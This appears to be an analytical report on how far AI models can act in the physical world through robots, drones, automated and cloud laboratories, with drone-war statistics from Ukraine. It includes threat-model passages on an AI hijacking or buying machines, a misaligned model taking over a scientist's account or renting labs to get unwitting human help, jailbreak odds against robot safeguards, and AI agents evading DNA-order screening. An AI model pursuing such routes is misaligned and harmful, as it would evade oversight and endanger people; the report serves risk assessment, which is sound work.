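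The Mercedes trial used the same arrangement, with one Google model tracking the job's progress while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The planning model also has to detect when a step is finished. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* gives the example of when to stop pouring coffee. On tests of that kind, the model was 91.3% accurate, with an average timing error of just under a second. A one-second error may be acceptable when sorting brackets, but a fast drone can travel a long way in that time, so its flight controller has to handle anything urgent.

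Berman and colleagues measured how much the fast controller contributes. They gave twelve models several ways of operating the same machines, with 35 trials in most settings. They paused the simulator while models chose motor commands so that slow responses would not hurt their results. Even so, no model got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor. The better models could keep a four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds. On kitchen tasks with a robot arm, such as putting a plate on a stove, models that directed the arm's movements themselves each succeeded in between 0% and 5.5% of 200 trials.

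Every language model did much better at the kitchen tasks when a pretrained vision-language-action model proposed movements for it to accept, change or replace. But the pretrained model did even better alone, because the language models kept overriding good movements. Their supervision helped on three new tasks that the pretrained model could not do at all, where the strongest language models sometimes succeeded.

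Berman and colleagues conclude that testing a model by itself will understate what it can do as part of a robotic system. This matters if an AI hijacks or buys machines, because the fast controller usually comes with the machine. Pretrained walking controllers are widely available for commercial robot dogs, and a drone needs a flight controller to fly. An AI that obtained such a machine would therefore not have to solve fast control, the problem models are worst at.

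A language model can also write control software in advance that then runs without it, so the model's slowness hardly matters in flight. The cost of using the model also doesn't rise with the number of machines, whereas a model that thinks through every movement at $115 a task costs that much again for each robot. The finished program can run on a thousand drones for little more than the price of the computers they already carry, though they would all share its bugs.

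Extending a robot foundation model to a new job is harder than copying a program, because these models learn largely from demonstrations. Typically, a person guides a robot through a task by remote control hundreds of times, and developers train the model on the recordings, as an interviewee explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. The method works better than many engineers expected. Robots from Physical Intelligence can insert keys and spread peanut butter using only cameras, without sensing force.

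General language models can attempt a task without those demonstrations, but they lack some of the physical know-how that demonstrations teach. In a simulated contest called RoboColiseum, four general models beat specialised robot models at following instructions and judging space, according to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. But all four lost to a specialised model at jobs such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly and couldn't lift it until someone told it to hold the handles.

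Performance also depends on how much freedom the general model has in controlling the robot. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on a two-armed robot for Toloka, a company that sells AI training data. When Astra used camera images to guide the robot's movements, it succeeded in 90% of attempts at a hard object-selection test, compared with 30% for conventional robot software. When it could only choose from a list of ready-made movements, using text descriptions of the scene, it succeeded in 25% of attempts at an easier test. Each attempt using camera images cost about $5.

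### Robot dogs and a drone in an office

Anthropic's experiments with robot dogs offer the most direct comparison between AI models and people. In the first, eight Anthropic researchers who were not robotics experts split into two teams and tried to program the dogs to fetch a beach ball. *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with access to Anthropic's Claude model took about half as long as the team without it. Claude Opus 4.1, then Anthropic's best model, could not do the job without people and got stuck trying to connect to the robot.

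Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the task to Claude Opus 4.7 alone in *Project Fetch*. Over three trials, it took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds to complete the four programming tasks that both human teams had finished, including connecting to the dog's sensors. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes and the team without it 361. A researcher still plugged in the laptop, approved the model's commands and told it when to move on.

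The model got the robot dog into position behind the ball but never controlled the push well enough to bring the ball back. The original teams had also failed to write a program that did this, although after some practice they could nudge the ball back using a hand-held controller. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that worked. Pushing a ball doesn't require hands, so the model's failure suggests that the hard part is reacting to an object that keeps moving in unexpected ways.

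Anthropic's *Project Pilot*, run jointly with the testing company Andon Labs, asked AI models to write software that would let a small drone find a particular person in an office and follow them. The consumer drone cost about $100, according to OODA Loop's *AI wrote the code to make a $100 drone stalk a person*. Andon Labs divided the job into five parts: mapping the office, working out where the drone was, flying between rooms, spotting the person, and following them. It tested 15 models from three developers in simulation. For comparison, its staff, who were AI experts but not full-time roboticists, wrote software for each part with the help of AI coding tools.

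Claude Fable 5 did best. It matched or beat the human team's software on four of the five parts in at least one of ten simulated runs, and on three parts on average. On the fifth part, mapping, the best result reached only about 47% of the team's score. On the real drone, Fable 5's software followed a person more closely than the team's did, but it could not get from one room to another. Errors in the map made the software's estimate of the drone's position inaccurate, and the drone flew at a wall that the software had mistaken for a doorway.

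Anthropic found that models' best runs are about six months ahead of their average performance. A surgeon or an airline would need the average to be good enough, but a controller with a supply of expendable drones can make more use of the best run, as in the parcel example. However, the ten runs took place in a simulator, where failures had no consequences.

Andon Labs tested the real drone in one office with a few people, not outdoors or in crowds. The drone moved slowly, and no one tried to make it fail. The test therefore provides reasonable evidence of whether an AI can write the software for a cheap drone, but much weaker evidence of how often such drones would succeed against people who had prepared for them.

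### Is moving easier than handling?

The argument for cheap machines assumes that reaching a place is easier than doing careful work there. The humanoid test fits this assumption well, since the robot walked perfectly but cleaned almost no dishes. But robots can now handle some objects fairly reliably, as the results below show. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives the figures for Gemini Robotics 2, and 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives those for version 2.5. Both sets of figures are Google's own.

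| Controller | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, robot arm | Put a block in a bowl | 19 of 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra, robot arm | Fit a round puzzle piece into its slot | 2 of 20 |
| Gemini Robotics 2, humanoid hand | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| Gemini Robotics 2, humanoid hand | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Close a toolbox lid | 93%, up from 0% |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Take down a hanging mug and put it on a table | 75%, up from 29% |
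| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Sweep rubbish into a dustpan | 52%, up from 0% |

The precision a task requires seems to explain the differences better than whether the robot touches anything. Fitting a puzzle piece takes more precision than dropping a block into a bowl, where it can land anywhere. The light bulb result is especially relevant to the difference between disruption and self-sufficiency, because the same hand was far better at taking the bulb out than at putting it in. This is only one pair of tasks, but there is reason to expect the same pattern elsewhere, because a part can usually be removed despite small errors in angle and position that would stop it from going back in.

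Moving a machine around is easier for a language model than handling objects only when the machine comes with a good controller. Without one, handling can be easier, because a robot arm on a fixed base can wait for a slow model to decide what to do next, while a walking robot falls over and a drone drops out of the air. In tests by Berman and colleagues, models directing an arm occasionally succeeded fully, but none got a humanoid to stand up. So language models do better with drones than with robot hands because decades of engineering have made drones easy for people to fly, and engineers have not yet made hands as easy to use.

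AI models still navigate poorly, even with a good controller. On eleven navigation tasks with a simulated robot dog, the best model that Berman and colleagues tested scored 54 out of 100. They also asked models to walk a real robot dog once around the corridors of an office using its camera, and every model failed. The models missed turns or treated a turn as complete when the dog had not turned. In a different task, Grok 4.1 Fast detected its target table's reflection in a glass door and sent the dog charging at the glass until the researchers stopped it. Claude Opus 4.6 walked the dog into a small bin after deciding that the bin was out of the way.

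These models are older than the ones that walked the simulated humanoid perfectly, and the humanoid test may also have been easier. Of the aids that Berman and colleagues tried on the navigation tasks, telling the model its compass heading worked best, and it helped every model. An extra overlay showing distance made little difference. These results suggest that the models lacked information about where they were and which way they faced, more than a detailed view of the scene.

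Outdoors, a drone can get its position from satellites, so it may not need the skill that the models lacked in the office. But jamming would block the satellite signal for the whole fleet at once, and a model that can fly to any address with a good signal may barely be able to navigate without one.

Poor images could have a similar effect. In RoboColiseum, adding visual noise and blocking part of the lens lowered the scores of all four language models, which came from three companies. Glare, smoke or a dirty lens might therefore affect a fleet even if its owner used models from several developers to avoid shared failures.

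A model can also learn from losing a machine. On simple control problems in simulation, Berman and colleagues found that newer models did better than older ones mainly by adjusting after failed attempts, while their first attempts were often little better. If this carried over to drones, the twentieth drone would have a better chance than the first, and assuming a fixed success rate would understate what a fleet could do. But the simulated problems stayed the same between attempts, whereas defenders would also learn from each drone and could change the problem before the next one arrived. Berman and colleagues also tested two models on longer courses that had to be planned in one go, and even twenty practice runs did not help.

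Speed and reliability still limit AI models outside the simulator. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on MIT's website, says that language models are slow because they think slowly and their commands travel over the internet, and that they may be less reliable than established robot software. It predicts that both problems will shrink. The experiments also leave out most of the work of running a fleet, since people provided the machines and no test required a model to keep one working for weeks.

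### Whether safeguards hold when a model has a body

AI companies train chat models to refuse many harmful requests, but this training works less well when the model controls a machine. *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times* (Leong, 2026) reports on a safety benchmark in which leading models connected to a robot arm carried out dangerous physical tasks up to 97% of the time. That is the highest figure, not an average, and a model might agree to stab a doll because it can see that no one will get hurt. The safeguard would then depend on the model seeing correctly, and models sometimes make visual errors, such as mistaking a reflection for a table.

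People have also deliberately got around the safeguards, as in the jailbreaking experiments that Perlo and colleagues reviewed, but newer models resist such attacks better. Google tests this with several hundred harmful prompts that look like ordinary requests to a robot. 凤凰网科技 reports that the older planning model Gemini Robotics ER 2 resisted 82% of them and the newer Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5%. The 99.5% score is for a general model, not for Gemini Robotics 2.5, which moved the arms in the factory.

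An attacker can improve the odds of success by trying repeatedly. If every new prompt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need four tries for a better-than-even chance of at least one success against the older model and 139 against the newer one. Someone who learned from each refusal might need fewer. A company that watched for repeated refusals could stop the attempts early, but only if the model ran on its own servers.

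Many harmful uses of a machine don't require a suspicious request. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in AI-controlled machines, that an instruction with no harmful words can still lead to a dangerous movement, and that text filters do not check what the movement will do. The office drone shows a related problem. A rescue team and a stalker could both ask for software that finds a person from a photograph and follows them, and nobody could tell from the code which of them had asked.

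These tests measure whether a model goes along with a harmful request, so they mainly address misuse. A misaligned model could cause harm without being asked. Feng and colleagues recommend checking each planned action against physical limits and building hardware safeguards that block dangerous commands. Such safeguards would work against a misaligned model as well as a malicious user, because they do not depend on the model refusing. But they are easiest to justify on expensive robots that work near people, and a manufacturer has less reason to add them to a $100 drone.

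## AI in automated laboratories

Ordinary laboratory work requires a lot of careful handling, which robots still struggle with, though engineers can sometimes redesign a job so that it needs very little. *Infrastructure First* (2026) breaks down a routine water-quality test at a Chinese research institute into 34 manual operations of 22 kinds, including pressing buttons, using touchscreens, and repeatedly positioning electrodes and beakers precisely. A robot that got each operation right 95% of the time, with no retries, would complete the test in about 17% of attempts.

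### Laboratories built for machines

Most automated biology laboratories avoid this problem by putting samples in microplates, plastic trays with rows of small wells that serve as test tubes. Manufacturers make the trays to a standard size, so the same gripper can lift any of them. Liquid-handling machines fill the wells, and fixed arms carry the plates from one instrument to the next.

Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, runs a laboratory of this kind in Boston. It consists of carts, each with one instrument, such as a liquid handler, a centrifuge or an incubator, and an arm that moves plates in and out of it. A track carries the plates between carts. Scheduling software controls what each machine does and when, and can run many experiments at once. The arms need hardly any dexterity because they always pick up objects of the same shape.

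Automated laboratories can run only experiments that suit their equipment. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall quotes James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, who says that existing laboratories can automate some experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. Robots with more general skills might remove this limit. *LabVLA* (2026) introduces a robot foundation model for laboratory benches, but its tests on a real robot cover only four tasks on one type of arm. According to the paper, a person still does the physical lab work in most AI-assisted research.

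### One experiment from design to result

OpenAI and Ginkgo used the Boston laboratory to look for a cheaper way to make a harmless fluorescent protein. They used cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins without growing living cells. It combines DNA with the contents of broken-open cells and many chemicals whose interactions are hard to predict. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe six rounds of experiments that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, designed over six months.

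For each plate, GPT-5 designed 78 mixtures, and the machines made four copies of each. They put 20 microlitres, less than a drop, into each well and usually kept the plate warm for 20 hours. Then they measured how brightly each well glowed, which shows how much protein it contains. GPT-5 received the results as a data file, wrote its interpretation in a laboratory notebook and designed the next round. People still did part of the work at every stage.

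| Stage | What GPT-5, software and machines did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Chose the ingredients and the amount of each | Set the goal, the permitted volumes and the list of available ingredients |
| Checking | Rejected designs the laboratory could not carry out | Wrote the rules for the check and tightened them after an error got through |
| Supplies | Suggested more than 20 new ingredients | Bought the ones on sale, made the cell extract, arranged the DNA and prepared the solutions |
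| Running a plate | Dispensed liquids, moved and warmed plates, measured the glow | Wrote the instrument protocols, loaded supplies and unloaded used plates |
| Learning from results | Analysed the data and planned the next round | Gave GPT-5 new software and a key research paper, and improved the cell extract and DNA |
| Retesting the best mixtures | Repeated them in plates with larger wells | Repeated them by hand in tubes |

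Altogether, the laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates. The cheapest made the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the best published recipe, which cost $698 per gram. But the $422 figure comes from a test that people did by hand in tubes, where reactions get more oxygen than in plates. In the small-well plates, which the machines handled throughout, another of GPT-5's mixtures yielded almost three times as much protein as the published recipe, although its results varied a lot between copies of the same reaction.

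It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-5. By the fourth round, when performance jumped, staff had improved the cell extract and the DNA, and had given GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis software and the paper that contained the record recipe. The improvement was also measured against that published recipe, not against scientists or simpler software using the same robots. Still, GPT-5 did contribute ideas of its own. Before it had access to the paper, it had suggested several of the ingredients that keep that recipe's cost low.

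Only two of the 480 plates in the six rounds had basic design faults. That count excludes designs that failed the automatic check, and the team asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as they needed because they expected some to fail. In one of the faulty plates, a unit conversion error left only sugars in the wells.

People had to fix other problems at the bench. In the first round, copies of the same mixture often gave very different results, which GPT-5 pointed out in its notebook. Ginkgo's staff tested the solutions by hand, diluted some so that the machines could dispense them accurately, and changed others that were forming solids. Typical variation between copies then fell to 17%. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) says that the system needed people to make such improvements and handle ingredients, and that the savings apply to only one protein so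 far. When the team tried one mixture on twelve other proteins, the mixture made only six of them in amounts large enough to see in a standard test.

### How far other laboratories run by themselves

Laboratory automation is older than today's language models. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) cites a mobile robot, reported in 2020, that ran 688 chemistry experiments in eight days. Language models made it possible to start experiments from a written request. In 2023 the developers of Coscientist, a system built on GPT-4, tested it on six chemistry tasks. It could search the literature, write code and operate laboratory equipment, but *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that the Coscientist paper called this semi-autonomous.

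The A-Lab at Berkeley makes new materials from powders, which it mixes, bakes and scans without anyone in the room. In 2023 its team reported making dozens of new materials in 17 days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and a correction in January 2026 changed the count to 36 of 57 target compounds. Part of the dispute was about the automated analysis that identified the products, so running the robots may have been easier than working out what they had made.

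The A-Lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026). But the robots can't always recover when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out. When they can't, the work stops and the system alerts a graduate student, who can look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the fault remotely. Early on, the team also had to rig up a fake finger so the robots could start one of the machines.

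A Google system does more of its own checking. It keeps a digital model of the workbench, including the arm's position, the liquid in each well and the stock of pipette tips, and checks for collisions and other faults before it sends a command. In one search for better molecules, its candidate appeared to work until a control test showed that it did not recognise the target. The system changed its design rules and got better results in the next round. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026) reports that Google still calls the system a research prototype, and that scientists review the designs, check the plans and supervise the robot. *多伦多大学团队提出“自建实验室”* (DeepTech深科技, 2026) reports that a University of Toronto team has also had an AI build a digital model of a laboratory and complete a real chemistry experiment.

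Automated laboratories are still too few or too limited to test ideas as fast as AI produces them. In a 2026 survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT of 637 scientists, about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Hall notes that the survey used online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

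Interpreting results can also be a bottleneck. The brightness of a glowing protein gives the model a simple number, but everyday laboratory work also produces failed experiments and ambiguous images. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks that test how well agents handle such data.

### Do novices lack skill or knowledge?

An AI can also get laboratory work done by advising a person. How much its advice helps depends on whether people fail for lack of knowledge or lack of manual skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI advice helped 153 people with little laboratory experience. Participants had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to complete five tasks chosen for their relevance to biosecurity. About half could use the leading AI models of mid-2025,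 without the usual safety filters, and the rest had only the internet.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The AI group succeeded more often on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further through the steps, but most of these differences could have been due to chance. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. It is therefore better evidence against a very large benefit than against a modest one.

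AI helps much more when the work stays on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate on biology problems than novices with only the internet. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also finds that models outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and answering troubleshooting questions. AI may help novices less in the laboratory because they lack manual skill, which text cannot easily teach. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube, where they could watch someone do the work, as more helpful than any single AI model.

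But the AI group also received a lot of bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and AI conversations for one of the tasks. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 17 never asked for materials. Another 31 used the wrong materials or the wrong method in their last attempt, although they could have made both choices correctly using only a computer. That left 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did.

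The success rate was 16% for the whole group but 41% for those who made the right choices. The 41% may overestimate how often the others would have succeeded with the right choices, because people who choose well may also work more carefully. Even so, more people seem to have failed at this task for lack of knowledge than for lack of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models avoid several mistakes that older ones made, so a new trial might well show a larger benefit. Manual skill would still matter, since 17 of the 29 people who made the right choices failed.

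GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the effect AI would have in real life. Participants in this trial did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials, but they also had no robots to do the work for them. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate what AI could add when people combine it with automated equipment. An automated laboratory supplies much of the manual skill that the novices lacked, at least for the experiments it can run.

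### What cloud laboratories check

A cloud laboratory rents out this kind of automation to customers who order experiments over the internet. There don't seem to be many, and *No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a forum post, argues against inflated counts. The first ones opened in the United States and Britain, followed by China, Canada and Singapore, according to *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025). In a small industry, a few companies could introduce better safety checks for most of the market.

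Before running an order, a laboratory can check that its machines can do the work, that the customer is who they claim to be, and that the experiment has a legitimate purpose. The automatic check on GPT-5's designs covered only the first. But the set-up also limited GPT-5 to a list of ingredients, and staff wrote all the protocols. This resembles the least-functionality rule that the RAND researchers proposed for robots. Such limits work regardless of who the customer is, but a company that sells flexible access to its equipment has a commercial reason to keep the list of ingredients long.

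Checks on customers and their purposes appear weaker. Brockmann and colleagues say that established chemical and biological companies usually know their legal duties well, while newer businesses often know much less about theirs and have weaker compliance systems, or none. They warn that limited screening might not deter a determined customer who can hide their identity and intentions. They add that a cloud laboratory would usually help with only certain steps of a weapons programme.

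Their recommendations mostly aim to get companies to follow export controls, the rules on sending sensitive equipment, software and knowledge abroad. They want governments in the European Union and the Australia Group, whose 43 participants coordinate such controls, to write guidance and contact cloud laboratories directly. That should help honest companies that don't know the rules, but it would do less about a customer who lies, unless the companies also learned to spot suspicious orders. Coefficient Giving suggested that a system able to run biological laboratories by itself might already pose a catastrophic risk, but it treats the danger from cloud laboratories and the right controls for them as open questions.

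There is little public evidence that cloud laboratories' checks on orders work. Suppliers of synthetic DNA also screen orders for dangerous material, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents did better than the median human expert on a test of evading that kind of screening. Cloud laboratories receive different kinds of orders, so the result may not carry over, but it suggests that they should not rely on checking the wording of a request. Independent testers could measure how well the checks work by placing harmless but suspicious-looking orders and counting how many the laboratories question.

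Identity checks work less well against AI systems. An AI that took over a real scientist's account would pass a check on that scientist, and AI agents can already buy some goods and services in their own right. It would be better to check what an order would produce, because that doesn't depend on who placed it.

### Renting a laboratory compared with losing drones

Cloud laboratories are almost the opposite of expendable hardware. They contain millions of dollars' worth of instruments (Ireland, 2022, *What are Cloud Labs?*) and stay in one building. But customers subscribe instead of buying the instruments. An annual subscription often costs less than a single piece of equipment, according to an enthusiastic article in the trade publication R&D World.

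Experiments in an automated laboratory are expendable in the same way as the drones, since most can fail as long as a few succeed. At the published recipe's price of $1,676 per litre, the ingredients for one of GPT-5's 20-microlitre reactions would cost about 3 cents. The price of one $500 drone from the parcel example would buy ingredients for about 15,000 reactions. Testing 36,000 mixtures four times each would cost about $4,800 in ingredients, excluding plates, pipette tips, machine time and staff.

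Running many experiments can make up for not knowing which ones to run, but only if the laboratory can recognise a success quickly and easily. The fluorescent protein was ideal for this approach because a machine could measure its glow in thousands of wells. The approach would work poorly if each result needed weeks of observation or an animal test.

Shared faults are also a problem in automated laboratories. One badly prepared solution can spoil every well that uses it, and more copies of the same mixture won't help. The customer also depends on the laboratory's owner, who can close the account or turn off the machines. Either would stop all of the customer's experiments there, whereas a drone operator who loses half a fleet can still use the rest. Renting from several laboratories would reduce the risk, as using several drone designs did for the parcel company, but there are few to choose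 from.

An AI could cause less immediate disruption with a laboratory than with a drone, because whatever the laboratory makes stays in the building until someone takes it out. Coercion would be even harder if it depended on a service that the owner could withdraw. There is also little evidence that automated laboratories can sustain themselves, since one jammed rack can stop the A-Lab and Ginkgo's machines rely on people for supplies.

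An AI that rented a cloud laboratory could get human help without recruiting accomplices. The laboratory's staff already prepare solutions and load plates as part of their jobs, and they may never learn what a customer's experiment is for.

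## Results, losses and labour in Ukraine's drone war

In Ukraine, two armies have spent more than four years trying to stop each other's drones, which makes the war by far the largest test of expendable hardware. The machines in the robot tests and automated laboratories faced no such opposition. Most figures from the war come from governments and soldiers with a stake in how it appears to be going, so they need careful reading.

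### How many drones, and at what price

Seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022. By 2025, more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian Army study that draws on 38 interviews. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, puts Ukraine's 2025 output closer to 3 million and Russia's at about 2 million. Molloy also reports that Ukraine used an average of more than 200,000 drones a month that year, or at least 2.4 million in total. That fits the lower production figure better, though the higher one could still be right if many drones were stockpiled or broke before use.

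Output has grown a lot since then. In November 2026 Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, estimated that Ukraine would make 8–9 million FPV drones in 2026, not counting bombers, fixed-wing drones or interceptors, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*. In July, President Volodymyr Zelensky had put production at 10 million drones a year, with a target of 20 million, according to Struck-Feshchenko (2026), *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*. The two numbers are compatible if Zelensky's covers more types. Both men have reason to show foreign donors what their money buys, and Firsov argued in the same interview that Ukraine could turn the war if Europe tripled its support. RBC-Ukraine cites Ukrainian intelligence that Russia plans to make 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026, but Russia may not meet that target, and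 Ukraine benefits from making the threat look large.

Headlines can add further errors. Ukraine's defence ministry said in October that its procurement agency had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025. The headline of Powers (2026), *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, misreported this as a 370% jump in production. The ministry's figure means that deliveries to one buyer rose by about 270%.

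In late August, Ukraine appeared to be launching 300 long-range drones a day and planning to launch 1,000, though reports disagreed about whether these figures meant launches or production. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) says "produced" in its summary, but quotes Zelensky as setting a goal of 1,000 drones a day "for long-range strikes against Russia", from a current average of 300. Kryzhanivska (2026), in the weekly newsletter *Ukraine Drone Brief*, also takes the figures to mean drones used in strikes. The French analyst Clément Molin calculated from both sides' official statements that Ukraine was launching about 237 a day in April, which supports this reading.

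Launches have probably risen well above 300 a day since then. Russia's defence ministry reported destroying 15,848 Ukrainian drones in November, or 528 a day, according to *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026). Russia has an incentive to exaggerate, but even 60% of that figure would exceed 300 a day, not counting the drones that got through.

Prices vary even more than production figures. A radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350, according to the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026). *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* (2026), an article in Small Wars Journal, uses a figure of about $1,200. Ukraine's long-range drones cost $20,000–80,000 each, according to *Disrupting Russian Air Defence Production* (2025) by the British defence think tank RUSI. Russia's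 long-range Shahed-type drones, first bought from Iran, cost at least $35,000.

### Casualties and confirmed hits

Drones cause roughly four in five of the war's casualties. Euromaidan Press' *Tanks hide, evacuations take days, and drones cause 80% of casualties* (2026), which summarises findings by Reuters, says the share grew from under 10% to 80% in four years. A Latvian intelligence service estimated that drones caused 70–80% of deaths and injuries on both sides, according to AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026). Latvia supports Ukraine, but it has less reason than a drone unit or manufacturer to exaggerate the effect of drones.

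Some similar percentages measure different things. Ukraine's defence ministry said in July 2026 that drones strike around 90% of the Russian targets its forces hit, which include vehicles and drones as well as soldiers. In February Oleksandr Syrskyi, then the commander-in-chief, said that drones made up about 60% of the firepower used at the front, according to UNITED24 Media, a government outlet.

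The way Ukraine counts hits may also favour drones. Military Times (2026) describes a system that awards units points for confirmed hits. The points give crews a reason to record everything they can and to choose targets that score well. Verification makes it harder to invent a hit, but drones film their own approach, unlike artillery shells, so some artillery hits probably go uncounted.

### How many drones reach a target

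*Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* reports that Ukrainian sources usually put the success rate of FPV drones at 20–50%, with large differences between units and parts of the front. The 20% assumed for the parcel drones is at the bottom of that range. The success rate is even lower against heavily protected armoured vehicles, each of which took Ukrainian special forces an average of 10 to 15 drones to disable.

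National totals allow a rough check. Ukrainian drones made 200,218 verified hits in June 2026, according to *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026* (Hodunova, 2026). If Ukraine makes 8–9 million FPV drones a year and uses them at the same rate, that is one hit for every three or four drones. The true rate for FPV drones could be lower, because other types made some of the hits, or higher, if many FPV drones were still in storage.

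Estimates for Ukraine's long-range drones differ more. RUSI, using data from the Ukrainian armed forces, found that fewer than 10% of the munitions in Ukraine's strikes on Russia reached a target. When Ukraine sent 100–150 drones at a well-defended site, about 10 arrived, often doing negligible damage that Russia could repair quickly. In June 2026 an officer with command experience in the long-range drone programme said 20–30% get through, according to Defence Blog's *Cheap drones are beating Russia’s billion-dollar air defenses*.

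Both figures could be right for their time. Ukraine greatly increased its attacks on Russian air defences in the spring of 2026, which would have helped later drones reach their targets. But the officer was defending a programme he had helped to run, while RUSI was arguing that Russian air defences are strong enough to justify disrupting the factories that supply them.

Russia's drones have become harder to stop. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* found that the share of drones hitting something rose from 9% in March 2025 to 17% in December. Among only the types meant to strike, the December share was 28%. By Owl Insight's count, Russia launched 6,421 drones in November 2026 and Ukraine brought down about 82% of them.

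Much of Ukraine's recent difficulty in stopping Russian drones comes from jet-powered models, which are faster. In one week in late November, Ukraine shot down 77% of them and neutralised 91% of the other drones, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*. That left 255 jets and about 70 others, so jets made up nearly four-fifths of the drones that got through. On 6 December Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said that 80% of jets were being shot down but that the remaining 20% was still an awful situation, according to Fenbert (2026), in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*.

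Larger Russian raids did not reliably get a larger share of their drones through. The Institute for Science and International Security found that the hit rate in 2025 fell to 5% in some of the biggest and deepest attacks, but reached 40–50% when Russia sent 100–200 drones in a day. At those rates, 800 drones would make fewer hits (40) than 150 drones would (about 68). Distance probably explains much of the difference, because a drone that flies deep into the country passes more defenders.

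### The cost of a success

The table shows the average hardware cost per success, calculated the same way as for the parcel drones. The highest cost is more than 1,700 times the lowest.

| Drone and conditions | Price | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV, favourable case | $350 | 50% | $700 |
| FPV, unfavourable case | $1,200 | 20% | $6,000 |
| FPV against a heavily protected vehicle | $1,200 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 15 | $12,000–18,000 |
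| Ukrainian long-range drone, well-defended site, 2025 | $20,000–80,000 | About 10 in 100–150 | $200,000–1.2 million |
| Russian Shahed type, November 2026 | $35,000 | 18% | About $200,000 |
| Russian Shahed type, raid of 13–14 May 2026 | $35,000 | 6% | About $580,000 |

In the Russian figures, every drone that Ukraine did not bring down counts as a success, although some must have missed. The figures are also based on the minimum price, and the jets probably cost more.

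Dividing spending by verified hits gives another estimate, about $7,500 per hit. Ukraine's procurement agency awarded drone contracts worth $7.5 billion in the first half of 2026, and the ministry had counted more than a million verified hits by mid-July. The figure is too high for FPV drones alone, because the money also bought reconnaissance drones, interceptors and machines that had not yet arrived. But it excludes donated drones and everyone's pay, which would raise it.

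The cost per hit also changes from month to month. Hits almost doubled from 105,800 in January to the June total. If spending was the same each month, it fell from about $11,800 to $6,200 per hit. Winter weather may explain part of the change, since fog, ice and cold all affect small drones, and crews also gain experience. A sudden change in enemy defences can make a good drone nearly useless. Army Technology quotes an analyst who says even the best models can become redundant within a few weeks.

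### What defence does to the loss rate

Pilots have responded to jamming by spreading out over more frequencies and switching to digital links. Molloy reports that jamming equipment along the front can no longer cover the whole range. Some FPV drones avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot, but Army Technology reports that even these miss as much as 80% of the time.

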